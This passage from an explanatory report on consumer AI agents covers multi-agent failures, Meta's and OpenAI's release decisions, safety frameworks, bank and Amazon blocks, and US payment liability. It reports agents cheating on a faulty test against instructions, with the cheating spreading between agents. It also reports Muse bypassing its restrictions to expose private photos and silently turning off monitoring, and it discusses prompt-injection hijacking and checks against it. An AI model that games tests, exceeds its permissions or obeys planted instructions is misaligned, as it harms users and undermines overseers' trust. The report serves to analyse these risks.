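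The separate agents also did worse on requests that involved safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. These failures are more serious because the person who needs to eat early may assume that telling their own agent was enough.

Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by teams of Claude Opus 5 agents. Because results vary from run to run, 46% succeeded with no changes, but 73% succeeded when a simple software check blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Delivery apps could add such a check to shared orders without waiting for better models.

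Agents sometimes do better with less communication. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents could only book urgent patients by moving someone else's appointment. Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message one another and relied on shared notes. Clearer instructions made a bigger difference. Success rose from about 71% to 95% when agents were told not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to book before hanging up. A single agent without those instructions reached 84%.

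These simulations are good for finding ways a group can fail and for comparing fixes, because researchers can rerun the same situation many times. They are much worse at predicting how often real groups will fail. The researchers deliberately chose situations in which people's wishes conflicted, and most dinner orders are easier than that. Real friends would also talk to each other, and someone would probably notice that the side dish was missing. But real groups could also fail more often than the simulated ones, because the largest of these shared orders had only 16 people and no scammers.

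Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so a program written without cheating would fail. Agents could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, though their instructions forbade this. In one model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

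Rejecting cheats didn't fully solve the problem, because other agents could still learn from them how to cheat. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. After four rounds, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents had posted warnings.

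There are reasons not to expect this among consumers' agents yet. The tasks were all programming problems, and in most of the experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so cheating is not inevitable. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rules. Most importantly, the agents could read one another's work, while a dot or Muse agent normally can't see what a stranger's agent has done.

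That separation could weaken. In AISI's hacking exercise, later agents found and used instructions that an earlier one had posted publicly. A company might also let its agents share tips, such as how to get through a confusing checkout page. One agent could then discover that a shop refunds customers who say their parcel never arrived, and pass this on to thousands of others. Before releasing such a feature, the company could plant a dishonest tip in a test version and count how many agents use it.

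## How did the companies decide to release?

Meta delayed Muse for around five months to make it safer, then offered it to every adult in the US at once. OpenAI widened access in smaller steps, letting ChatGPT read bank data before it let agents spend money. Each company decided for itself how much risk of lost money or leaked messages to accept. AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do before releasing a model, but these frameworks mostly cover catastrophes.

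### Meta's delay

Meta's employees had been using Muse since early 2026. Sheasha wrote that it was the first time they had let software run unattended with access to their inboxes and calendars, and that this "didn't always work out as planned". In April, Meta postponed the release to make the product more secure, according to *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026).

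Meta hired security specialists during the delay. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June that three founders of Virtue AI, which makes security tools for companies that use AI, were joining Meta's superintelligence lab. Meta also had people attack Muse to find its weaknesses, and paid outside researchers for flaws they reported through a private programme.

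Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said at the launch that this work had allowed Muse to "cross the threshold", by which he meant that it met Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy, model performance and other measures. Without the numbers, outsiders can tell little about how strict those requirements are. For example, allowing one unapproved purchase in 10,000 would be a much stricter standard than allowing one in 50.

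Employees were still reporting problems in the week of the launch. Paul describes posts about Muse uploading sensitive information without permission. After someone asked it to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, Muse got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Another employee asked it to watch for tickets and other things that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors and sometimes turned off the monitoring for no apparent reason.

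These reports show that Muse still had privacy problems after a delay meant to fix them. They don't prove that Meta ignored its own standard, because a minimum standard can allow some failures. The monitoring fault looks less serious, but it could cost people money. Someone who hears nothing from Muse may assume that the tickets haven't gone on sale, when Muse actually stopped checking hours ago. Meta could reduce this risk by showing when Muse last checked and using ordinary software to alert the user if the checks stop.

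Meta was also still fixing the flaws that could have let someone break out of a Muse virtual machine. Koebler reported that the problem was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg. According to an internal post by Meta executives, the main security push began on 27 August, 12 days before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of the work probably continued after people had started connecting their accounts.

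At least one of the flaws was related to a weakness in Linux, the operating system Muse's machines run on, that became known in July. Meta could hardly have planned for that in April, and Koebler notes that a late security push isn't unusual before a major launch. But his source at Meta felt that the company wanted fixes that wouldn't delay the release. A company with a firm threshold should be prepared to delay a launch even if it learns of a problem only two weeks beforehand.

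### What Muse had at launch

At launch, Muse gave each user a separate virtual machine, hid stored passwords from the model, and logged its own actions. Its most important safeguard was Sentinel, the program that controls what leaves the virtual machine.

Suppose Muse needs to email someone about a car its user is selling. It can't contact the email service directly, so it sends the request to Sentinel. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorises the action. If there isn't one, it prompts the user. It can also block a request outright. Axios reported that users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period.

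Meta's executives told Axios that they let Muse carry on with lower-risk tasks the user had already authorised, so that users wouldn't get into the habit of approving requests reflexively. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means that a badly worded permission can do a lot of damage. Sentinel can easily check whether a user has allowed Muse to email buyers, but it would be much harder for it to determine whether a particular buyer should get the user's home address.

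Meta postponed one major protection until after launch. At launch, its policies prohibited it from looking inside users' virtual machines, but Meta's David Singleton acknowledged that it technically could. Meta promised a "Confidential VM" before the end of 2026, encrypted with a key that only the user holds. According to SiliconANGLE, it would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's hardware that even the computer's owner can't read.

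This should protect people from a prying employee or a criminal who breaks into Meta's systems. It wouldn't stop prompt injection, because the agent still has to read the user's emails to do its job. Sheasha wrote that Muse sends limited data outside the machine for "inference" (running the model), so that part of the system would need equivalent protection to keep the data private.

A confidential machine would also make it harder for Meta to catch a misbehaving agent by comparing its purchases with its user's requests. Meta could run that comparison inside the machine and send out only warnings, but someone would then have to check that the warnings didn't reveal private information.

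Meta could have waited for the Confidential VM before inviting the public to connect their accounts. It didn't, and millions of people set up Muse with weaker protection. They may not get the stronger protection unless Meta moves them over automatically.

### OpenAI's smaller steps

After Instant Checkout failed, OpenAI added new powers one at a time. It released read-only bank access in May 2026, dots in September, and Wallet, which requires approval for every purchase, in November.

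Some features of Wallet had more to do with getting shops to cooperate than with safety. Merchants had disliked paying a fee for Instant Checkout, and OpenAI initially takes no share of Wallet sales. The approval step is a safety measure, but it may also reassure shops and card networks that a customer won't later deny making the purchase.

OpenAI said it was starting small to learn from real use and to improve reliability with banks and payment networks. Luke Gebb of American Express, quoted by Inquisitr, said it made sense to begin "in a contained environment" and that OpenAI could "turn up the volume" when it chose. OpenAI extended Wallet to Plus subscribers in the US 19 days later.

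The 19 days before OpenAI widened access left little time for customers to complain. If purchases were spread evenly over those days, and billing dates evenly over a 30-day month, only about a third of the purchases would have appeared on a card statement by then. Everyone had approved their purchases, and people who check their banking app every day would have seen the charges sooner. But a wrong item, such as the wrong filter, might not have arrived yet. OpenAI could learn about mistakes faster by asking people, a day or two after delivery, whether they got what they wanted.

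Starting with the most expensive plan also has commercial advantages, because an always-on agent with its own computer costs more to run than a chatbot, and Pro subscribers pay at least $100 a month. So giving Wallet to fewer people at first doesn't by itself show that OpenAI was cautious. The order in which it added powers is better evidence, because OpenAI could have let dots make payments from the day they launched.

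Before releasing Operator, an earlier agent, OpenAI measured how often the agent asked for confirmation and how well a monitor caught prompt injections. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the model to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

Wallet also needs a measure of how often the basket on the approval screen differs from what the user requested. Testers could give a dot 1,000 shopping requests with known correct answers, including some for near-identical fridge filters, and count the wrong baskets. They could then show some of the wrong baskets to people and count how many they approve. If 3% of baskets are wrong and people approve half of those, about 15 of the 1,000 requests would end in a mistaken purchase. OpenAI's stated reasons for the limited launch were about what it hoped to learn, not about having met a target for such errors.

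### Limits at Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic limited their earlier browser agents more tightly than Gemini Spark and Claude Duet. When Anthropic began testing Claude in the Chrome browser in August 2025, it gave access to only 1,000 subscribers and blocked financial services websites. On other sites, Claude was supposed to ask before taking high-risk actions such as making purchases.

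Blocking a whole category of websites is crude because it stops users from getting help with something like a confusing mortgage page, but it works even if an attacker fools the model. Anthropic later offered the extension to many more people, so its small pilot was the first stage of a release.

Google chose to require user confirmation for sensitive actions rather than ban them. In December 2025, it said that its Chrome agent would ask the user before visiting sensitive sites such as banks, signing in with a saved password, or completing a purchase. It also added a second model to check whether each proposed action served the user's goal. That model receives information about the action but not the web page itself, so text planted in the page can't directly influence it.

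Sentinel checks whether the user has authorised a kind of action, while Google's second model checks whether the action makes sense for the task. A good consumer agent would probably have both checks. If the user asked for a water filter, the second check could stop the agent from buying printer ink even if the ink was within budget.

These rules applied to older products and don't establish what Spark or Duet can do now, but they show that OpenAI and Meta had alternatives to relying mainly on the user's approval.

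### What the safety frameworks cover

A safety framework names dangerous things a model might be able to do and sets thresholds for them. The company tests a model before release, and if the model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards or hold it back. The four companies' frameworks focus on broadly similar dangers:

| Company | Framework | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
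| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Biological and chemical weapons, automated research, sabotage by AI |

OpenAI's framework concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Consumer losses would almost never be that large. If 50 million people could use Wallet, a generous estimate, and each lost $1,000, the total would be $50 billion, well short of the definition.

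OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, as a precaution, and added the safeguards its framework requires at that level. The framework therefore affected the release of an agent that could shop, but the reason was what the agent might teach someone about biology, and a tendency to make the wrong purchases would not have triggered the same rule.

Meta's framework has a similar gap. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed a version of Muse Spark, the family of models behind Muse, in the framework's three areas. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers a later version, explains that Meta can release a model when the remaining risk in those areas is "moderate or lower". Meta tested prompt injection separately. In April, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* had acknowledged that the first Muse Spark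 was weak at resisting prompt injection, but Meta still released the model because it judged the catastrophic risks acceptable.

It was reasonable to release that model as a chatbot, because a chatbot that obeys a malicious web page can't do much. An agent with the same weakness could forward its user's inbox. Testing the model alone therefore can't establish whether Muse is safe, because its safety also depends on Sentinel, the virtual machine and the accounts people connect. Meta's Rule of Two addresses this, but it is advice on designing an agent and does not set a threshold for release.

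An outside evaluation had a similar limitation. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of whether the model could carry out cyberattacks, such as standard attacks on a network. These tests help show whether criminals could use Muse Spark for hacking, but they reveal very little about whether criminals could turn someone's Muse agent against its owner, because a model that is bad at hacking can still be easy to fool.

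Meta's October model, Muse Wonder, followed the same pattern. Meta couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, reached its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Meta promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon". This meant people could use the model before outsiders could read all the evidence. Meta also recommended human confirmation before irreversible actions, which is good advice but relies on whoever builds the product to add that step.

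This advice is more important for Muse Wonder because Meta trained it to try other approaches when it meets an obstacle. Meta tests the model's persistence with a benchmark called FocusBench. It also designed the model to check with users before important actions.

The frameworks come closer to covering fraud and persuasion. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, listed widespread economic damage from large-scale scams among the outcomes Meta wanted to prevent. But that referred to criminals using a model to scam people, not an agent losing its own user's money. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation that could cause harm on a severe scale. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main risk categories in April 2025 and said it would handle it through other policies.

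None of these frameworks seems likely to stop a launch because of ordinary consumer losses or privacy breaches, but other processes can. The best example is Muse's April delay, which Meta made over security without citing any catastrophic risk. The law can have a similar effect. Dots reached Europe later because of regulatory approvals, and a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, in force since 2020, requires Meta to review new products for privacy risks before releasing them.

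There is good reason to cover catastrophic risks in a separate document. If one document covered both bioweapons and mistaken hotel bookings, staff might spend most of their time on the bookings, because those happen every day. But companies could publish a second, simpler standard for agents. It might set a maximum rate of unapproved purchases, require that attacks still fail after many attempts, and specify how quickly the company must be able to switch off a faulty feature. Shah's threshold may already include such rules, in which case Meta would mainly have to publish them.

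Companies also rely on what they learn after release. Meta said in April that no evaluation is exhaustive, so it monitors live traffic for unexpected problems. Monitoring is sensible for faults that nobody could have predicted, but it is a weaker excuse for releasing a product with faults that employees had already reported.

### The pressure to launch

Meta had strong commercial reasons to release Muse. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) described Meta as trying to keep pace with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had all made major model announcements that week. Muse came out six days later. According to Paul, Muse is central to Meta's plan to earn billions of dollars from AI.

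PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* (2026) reported that Muse reached the top of the App Store rankings within ten days and that Meta's shares rose more than 11% in a single session. If Meta had been worth only $1 trillion beforehand, that rise would have added over $110 billion to its value. Share prices move for many reasons and can fall again, but executives would certainly have noticed such quick rewards.

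OpenAI unveiled dots three weeks after Muse came out. It must have been working on them for longer than that, so Muse can't be the reason dots exist. But Muse may have affected how soon OpenAI offered dots on cheaper plans, since Muse was free and dots initially cost at least $100 a month.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause covers catastrophic risks, but companies could easily apply the same reasoning to shopping agents, with less public scrutiny.

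Running costs also put pressure on Meta. SiliconANGLE reported that Muse users get up to 100 million tokens a week for free, and Meta expects most people to stay on the free plan. PYMNTS argued that this leaves the $100 plan and commissions from merchants to pay for the computing. If commissions become important, Meta will earn more when people buy more, and every extra approval screen will lose it some sales.

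The April delay, however, shows that competition didn't force Meta to release the product as soon as it worked. Agents like OpenClaw were already popular, yet Meta gave up months in which it could have been winning users. The pressure to release may have been harder to resist in late August, when the launch was less than two weeks away.

### Whether trust is a strong enough incentive

Zuckerberg has argued that companies already have good reasons to build safely, because people won't use agents they don't trust and companies face legal risks if they cause harm. Meta's conduct partly supports this. It postponed Muse, hired Virtue AI's founders and offered $300,000 for a report of a serious flaw, although no published framework required it to. A company with Meta's record on privacy may need to do more than others to persuade people to connect their email.

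The argument works best for faults that users can see. Users notice when an agent buys ten filters instead of one, and many would stop using it. Few can judge whether Sentinel is properly isolated from the agent. Muse topped the App Store before outside researchers had found most of its known flaws, and more than 10 million people had set it up by October, even though several security problems had made the news by then. They may have decided Muse was worth the risk, but many had probably never heard about the problems.

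The need to keep customers' trust also gives a company less reason to protect people who aren't its customers, because they have no subscription to cancel. The Meta employee's sister, whose Signal message Muse read, is one of these people.

Legal risk could fill some of these gaps, but penalties come late and may be small compared with the rewards. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a then-record $5 billion to settle privacy charges by the Federal Trade Commission, only about 7% of its revenue that year. Small losses spread across many people may never lead to a lawsuit.

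A company's incentives can differ from its users' interests even when the company is honest and well informed. Suppose Meta earns a 2% commission, or $4, on a $200 purchase, and an extra check would make 5% of buyers give up. The check would cost Meta an average of 20 cents per attempted purchase. If it also prevented one completely wasted purchase in every 500, it would save users an average of 40 cents per attempt. The check may well be worth having, but Meta would lose money by adding it unless it had to refund the wasted purchases or expected them to drive customers away.

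## Who can refuse the agent, and who pays when it goes wrong?

Banks and shops can refuse to deal with an agent, and in autumn 2026 several of the largest in the US did. If an agent gets through anyway and buys something its user didn't want, the user will usually bear the loss, though a credit card gives them more ways to get the money back than a bank transfer does. No US payment law clearly makes the company that built the agent pay.

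### What the banks announced

On 13 October 2026, Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. Hong reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) that Dimon considered such access too risky for both the bank and its clients. Citi, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab took similar positions that same week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

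Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. Bank of America's policy seems more temporary. Albu reported that the bank is limiting agents while it works out who is liable for their payments, and that it thinks a person should approve any money leaving an account. It is also working with agent developers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

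Customers of all four firms can still share their data through authorised connectors. Muse links to bank accounts through Plaid, so a JPMorgan customer should still be able to ask it how much they spent on restaurants last month, but they would have to pay the card bill themselves.

Banks had already found agents inside customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) summarised an Axios investigation, which found that many customers had given an agent their username and password, against their bank's terms of service. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that some agents appeared to have gone beyond their instructions, but that Reuters could not immediately verify what the banks had detected. Bank of America then asked customers to stop sharing their passwords, as Collins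 (2026) reported in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*.

It's hard to tell how common this is. PYMNTS reported that Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week. That is a tiny number for a company with tens of millions of accounts, but it includes only the attempts Schwab recognised.

*Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reported an earlier warning, on 24 September, from a coalition of global banks that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. This concern is fair for an agent that types a card number into a web form, but it applies much less to one that pays with a token.

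### Security and self-interest

The security case against customers sharing passwords with agents is strong, because the bank can't tell what the customer asked the agent to do. Blocking agent logins that use them is somewhat less convenient for customers, but it removes one of the riskiest ways to use an agent.

Other evidence in the debate is less relevant. Hong cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, about a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Banks should worry about such attacks, but locking out customers' own agents wouldn't prevent them, because the criminals didn't need a customer's permission.

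Banks could also lose money, because agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. PYMNTS reported that JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move spare money automatically. If outside agents can't do this, customers who want it will have to use the bank's tool, and the bank will decide which accounts the tool can move money to.

One way to separate the two motives is to look at transfers with almost no fraud risk. Suppose a customer's agent proposes moving $5,000 to a savings account in the customer's own name at another insured bank, and the customer confirms it in their usual banking app. A thief would gain nothing from this transfer, so a bank that refused it would have trouble explaining the refusal by security alone.

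Some financial companies give agents limited access. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to analyse their portfolios and place trades. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money. Scalable's incentives are the opposite of JPMorgan's, since an investment platform generally benefits when its customers trade more, but its limits show that a bank can give an agent more than read access without letting it take money out of the account.

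US regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to Albu. That is some evidence that the security concern is real, although regulators also have their own reasons to want deposits to stay where they are.

### Whether customers have a right to share their bank data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives Americans a right to their own financial data in electronic form. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued the open-banking rule to put this right into practice. The rule would have required banks to send a customer's data, free of charge, to any app the customer authorised. It covered balances, transactions and the details needed to start a payment, but it didn't require banks to let an outside app carry out transfers. So even in full force, the rule would not have overturned what the banks announced in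 October 2026.

The rule never took full effect. Banks sued on the day it came out, the CFPB decided under the Trump administration to rewrite it, and a federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing it in the meantime. *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026) reported that the administration was reviewing a new proposal by 5 August 2026. *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the bureau was moving to lift the ban on data-access fees. Experts quoted in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) expected another lawsuit, from either banks or financial technology companies, depending on how the fees work.

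Fees matter more for agents than for ordinary budgeting apps because an always-on agent may request data far more often. At one cent per request, checking an account once a day would cost the AI company $3.65 a year, and checking it every hour would cost about $88. Banks can reasonably ask AI companies to help pay for the systems they run, but a high fee would give those companies a reason to go back to passwords, which cost nothing and are much more dangerous.

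The rewrite could also affect whether AI companies have a right to the data. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, consumers' data rights also cover an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for them, and in 2025 the CFPB asked the public who should count as a representative. If the CFPB limits the term to people with a legal duty to put the consumer first, such as a guardian, Meta and OpenAI might get the data only if the banks agree to share it.

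Banks in the EU and the UK have less freedom to refuse an agent. They must let licensed companies start payments from a customer's account when the customer agrees, and can refuse them only for objective reasons, such as evidence of fraud. Meta or OpenAI would need a licence or a licensed partner, but a bank could not simply ban all outside agents from moving money.

### Amazon's refusal

Amazon began blocking Muse from its shop on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself as an agent and appeared to capture and store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta has said it keeps passwords in secure storage where Muse can't see them, so both companies could be right.

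According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

Amazon gave security and privacy as reasons for blocking Meta's Muse assistant, but *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) also placed the block in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. One of Amazon's own complaints, that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, is more about sales than safety. Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, much of it from sponsored products in search results. The older models that Allouah and colleagues tested tended to avoid products labelled "Sponsored", so a shop that earns part of its income from sponsored products has a good reason to dislike customers using agents.

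Amazon argues that a company offering to buy from other businesses should respect their decision not to take part. That principle is reasonable, and food delivery apps are supposed to treat restaurants the same way. But Amazon's own Buy for Me feature purchases goods from other shops' websites, and early in 2026 some small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking.

Before blocking Muse, Amazon tried to stop another company's agent in court. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop. Amazon's lawyers demanded that Perplexity stop this on 31 October 2025 (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued soon afterwards under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

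Amazon had a helpful precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, ruled that Facebook could revoke another company's access to its site even though users had given that company their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In March 2026, a lower court temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit reversed this. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling depended heavily on how Comet works. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to click. Those servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could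 make criminals of ordinary people who use agents.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case then went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers were more involved than the judges believed, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity for long.

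Dots and Muse may be in a weaker legal position than Comet. They mostly run on their companies' own machines, so the request to a shop comes from Meta's computer, for example, rather than the user's. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when they don't go through the user's computer.

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve an agent. A shop can block one without going to court, and it can enforce its terms against its own customers. The judges said so in a footnote quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Amazon told Muse users in a message that its customers had agreed to those terms. Meta would lose a sale if Muse were blocked, but a user who keeps trying to get Muse past the block could lose their Amazon account.

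Meta and Sierra, which makes AI for customer service, are working on a standard called Poppy that would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. This would address Amazon's complaint about secrecy. But shops can more easily block an agent that identifies itself, and if they do, developers will be tempted to build agents that pass for people. Standards like Poppy will probably be widely adopted only if some large shops and banks promise to admit the agents that use them.

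### A $900 purchase nobody wanted

Suppose a user asks an agent what a good espresso machine costs, and the agent buys one for $900. The shop sends what the agent ordered, and the machine works.

The sale is probably binding. Nearly every US state has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract even if no human reviewed it. The shop had no way of knowing that the user only wanted a price. Whether the user can get the $900 back depends largely on how the agent paid.

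**The user approved it.** The agent used ChatGPT Wallet, and the user glanced at the screen and scanned their face. If they paid by credit card, the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit their loss from unauthorised use to $50, but they authorised this payment. They also can't dispute the charge on the grounds that the shop didn't deliver the goods as agreed, because it did. They can only use the shop's returns policy. If the shop charges a 15% restocking fee, the mistake costs them $135.

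If the approval screen had instead described a different machine from the one in the basket, the user would never have agreed to buy what arrived, yet the shop would have done nothing wrong. The card issuer might refund the user and take the money back from the shop, which would then pay for a mistake made by OpenAI's software. Regulation Z has no category for this, so the outcome would depend on how the issuer and the card network interpreted their own rules.

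**The user gave standing permission.** If the user had allowed the agent to spend up to $1,000 a month on kitchen equipment, the $900 purchase was within the limit and the user has no better claim than before. If the limit was $200 and the software let the payment through anyway, the agent had no actual authority to make it. But under Regulation Z a payment can also be authorised if the buyer had "apparent authority", meaning that the user's conduct gave others good reason to think the buyer was allowed to make it. State law decides when apparent authority exists, and courts have had little chance to apply it to software.

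The user's complaint in that case is against the company that promised to enforce the limit. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a legal briefing, describes disputes between users and the platforms that pay on their behalf as the main unsettled risk.

**The agent used the user's shared password.** The seller wanted a bank transfer, so the agent logged in to the user's bank and sent $900. This is the worst case for the user, who has no card issuer to dispute the payment with and may be dealing with a private seller who doesn't accept returns.

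The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which the CFPB applies through Regulation E, covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, including debit card payments. A user who wants the protections of Regulation Z would need to give the agent a credit card instead. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a consumer whose password is stolen loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and usually at most $500 if they take longer but report it within 60 days of the statement.

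But there is an exception for consumers who hand over the means of access themselves. The regulation calls this an "access device", which under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* includes cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer. According to the official interpretation, which Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205* reproduces in an older version, someone who lets a relative or colleague make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority. If you give your brother your debit card and PIN to withdraw $100 and he withdraws $900, you are liable for the whole $900. The exception ends when you tell the bank that he may no longer use the account.

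If the same rule applies to agents, a user who shared a password loses $900, while a theft victim would have lost $50. The user should tell the bank as soon as they notice, because that protects them against the next transfer, though it won't recover the first.

### Is an agent a person?

The exception applies to a "person" to whom the consumer gave access. Regulation E, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines a person as a human being or an organisation. An AI model is neither, so a user could argue that the exception doesn't cover an agent and that the bank must refund the transfer.

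This argument has a problem, because a transfer counts as unauthorised only if a "person" other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent isn't a person, a court may decide that the user initiated the transfer with the agent as a tool. The Ninth Circuit reasoned this way about Comet's assistant, calling it "a tool, not a person". That ruling is only an analogy, since the court was interpreting a hacking law and declined to settle who is responsible for agents in other areas.

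The user could instead argue that the AI company, Meta, was the person who made the transfer. Meta is an organisation, it held the password, and its software sent the money. But if the user gave Meta the password, the exception applies and the user is liable again.

The user has a better argument if they shared the password only so that the agent could check their balance. The official interpretation makes a consumer fully liable when someone they authorized to make transfers exceeds that authority, and the user can argue that they never authorized any transfers. The bank would reply that the exception itself mentions only handing over access.

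Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is. Goodwin sees little doubt that, between user and bank, people who give their login details to someone else, or to an AI, are liable for the resulting payments unless they have told the bank to stop accepting those details or the bank broke its own security procedures. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same regulation. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, says the existing rules have "an uncertain application to agentic payments". Goodwin's reading fits the regulation's wording best, but banks can't be sure of it until a court or the CFPB addresses an agent directly.

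The user may have a stronger claim when an agent is hijacked than when it makes an ordinary mistake. If a criminal plants instructions in an email and the agent sends the criminal $900, someone other than the consumer has arguably initiated the transfer, and the consumer never gave that person access. The user might have difficulty showing what happened, because the bank sees the same correct login in both cases. But if the case reaches court, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires the bank to prove that the transfer was authorised.

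The CFPB could resolve much of this with a page of guidance. Its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* include answers updated in January 2025, before any of these products existed. Albu reported that US officials believe the law may need clarifying on how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong.

### What the companies' terms say

Meta's terms hold users responsible for what their agent does. The terms don't reduce what a bank owes under Regulation E, because consumers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. But they do make it harder to recover the $900 from Meta. The user would need to rely on a duty that Meta can't exclude by contract, such as the ban on deceptive business practices. Meta's statements about how Muse asks for permission could matter a good deal in such a case.

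With Wallet, OpenAI leaves purchase disputes mainly to the card's existing protections, which cover theft and dishonest shops but were never meant for bad choices by the buyer's own software. OpenAI's general US terms have also limited what it owes a customer to $100 or the amount they paid for the service in the previous year, whichever is larger. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, so even a user who won a claim for the $900 machine could be left $660 short. The terms also require individual arbitration for most disputes, which makes it difficult for thousands of people with small losses to sue together.

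Companies have some good reasons for terms like these. A $20 subscription can't pay for every purchase a customer regrets, and the company can't know everything the customer had in mind. But someone who reads that an agent is safe to shop with probably wouldn't guess that the company accepts so little of the risk.

### How Europe treats the same purchase

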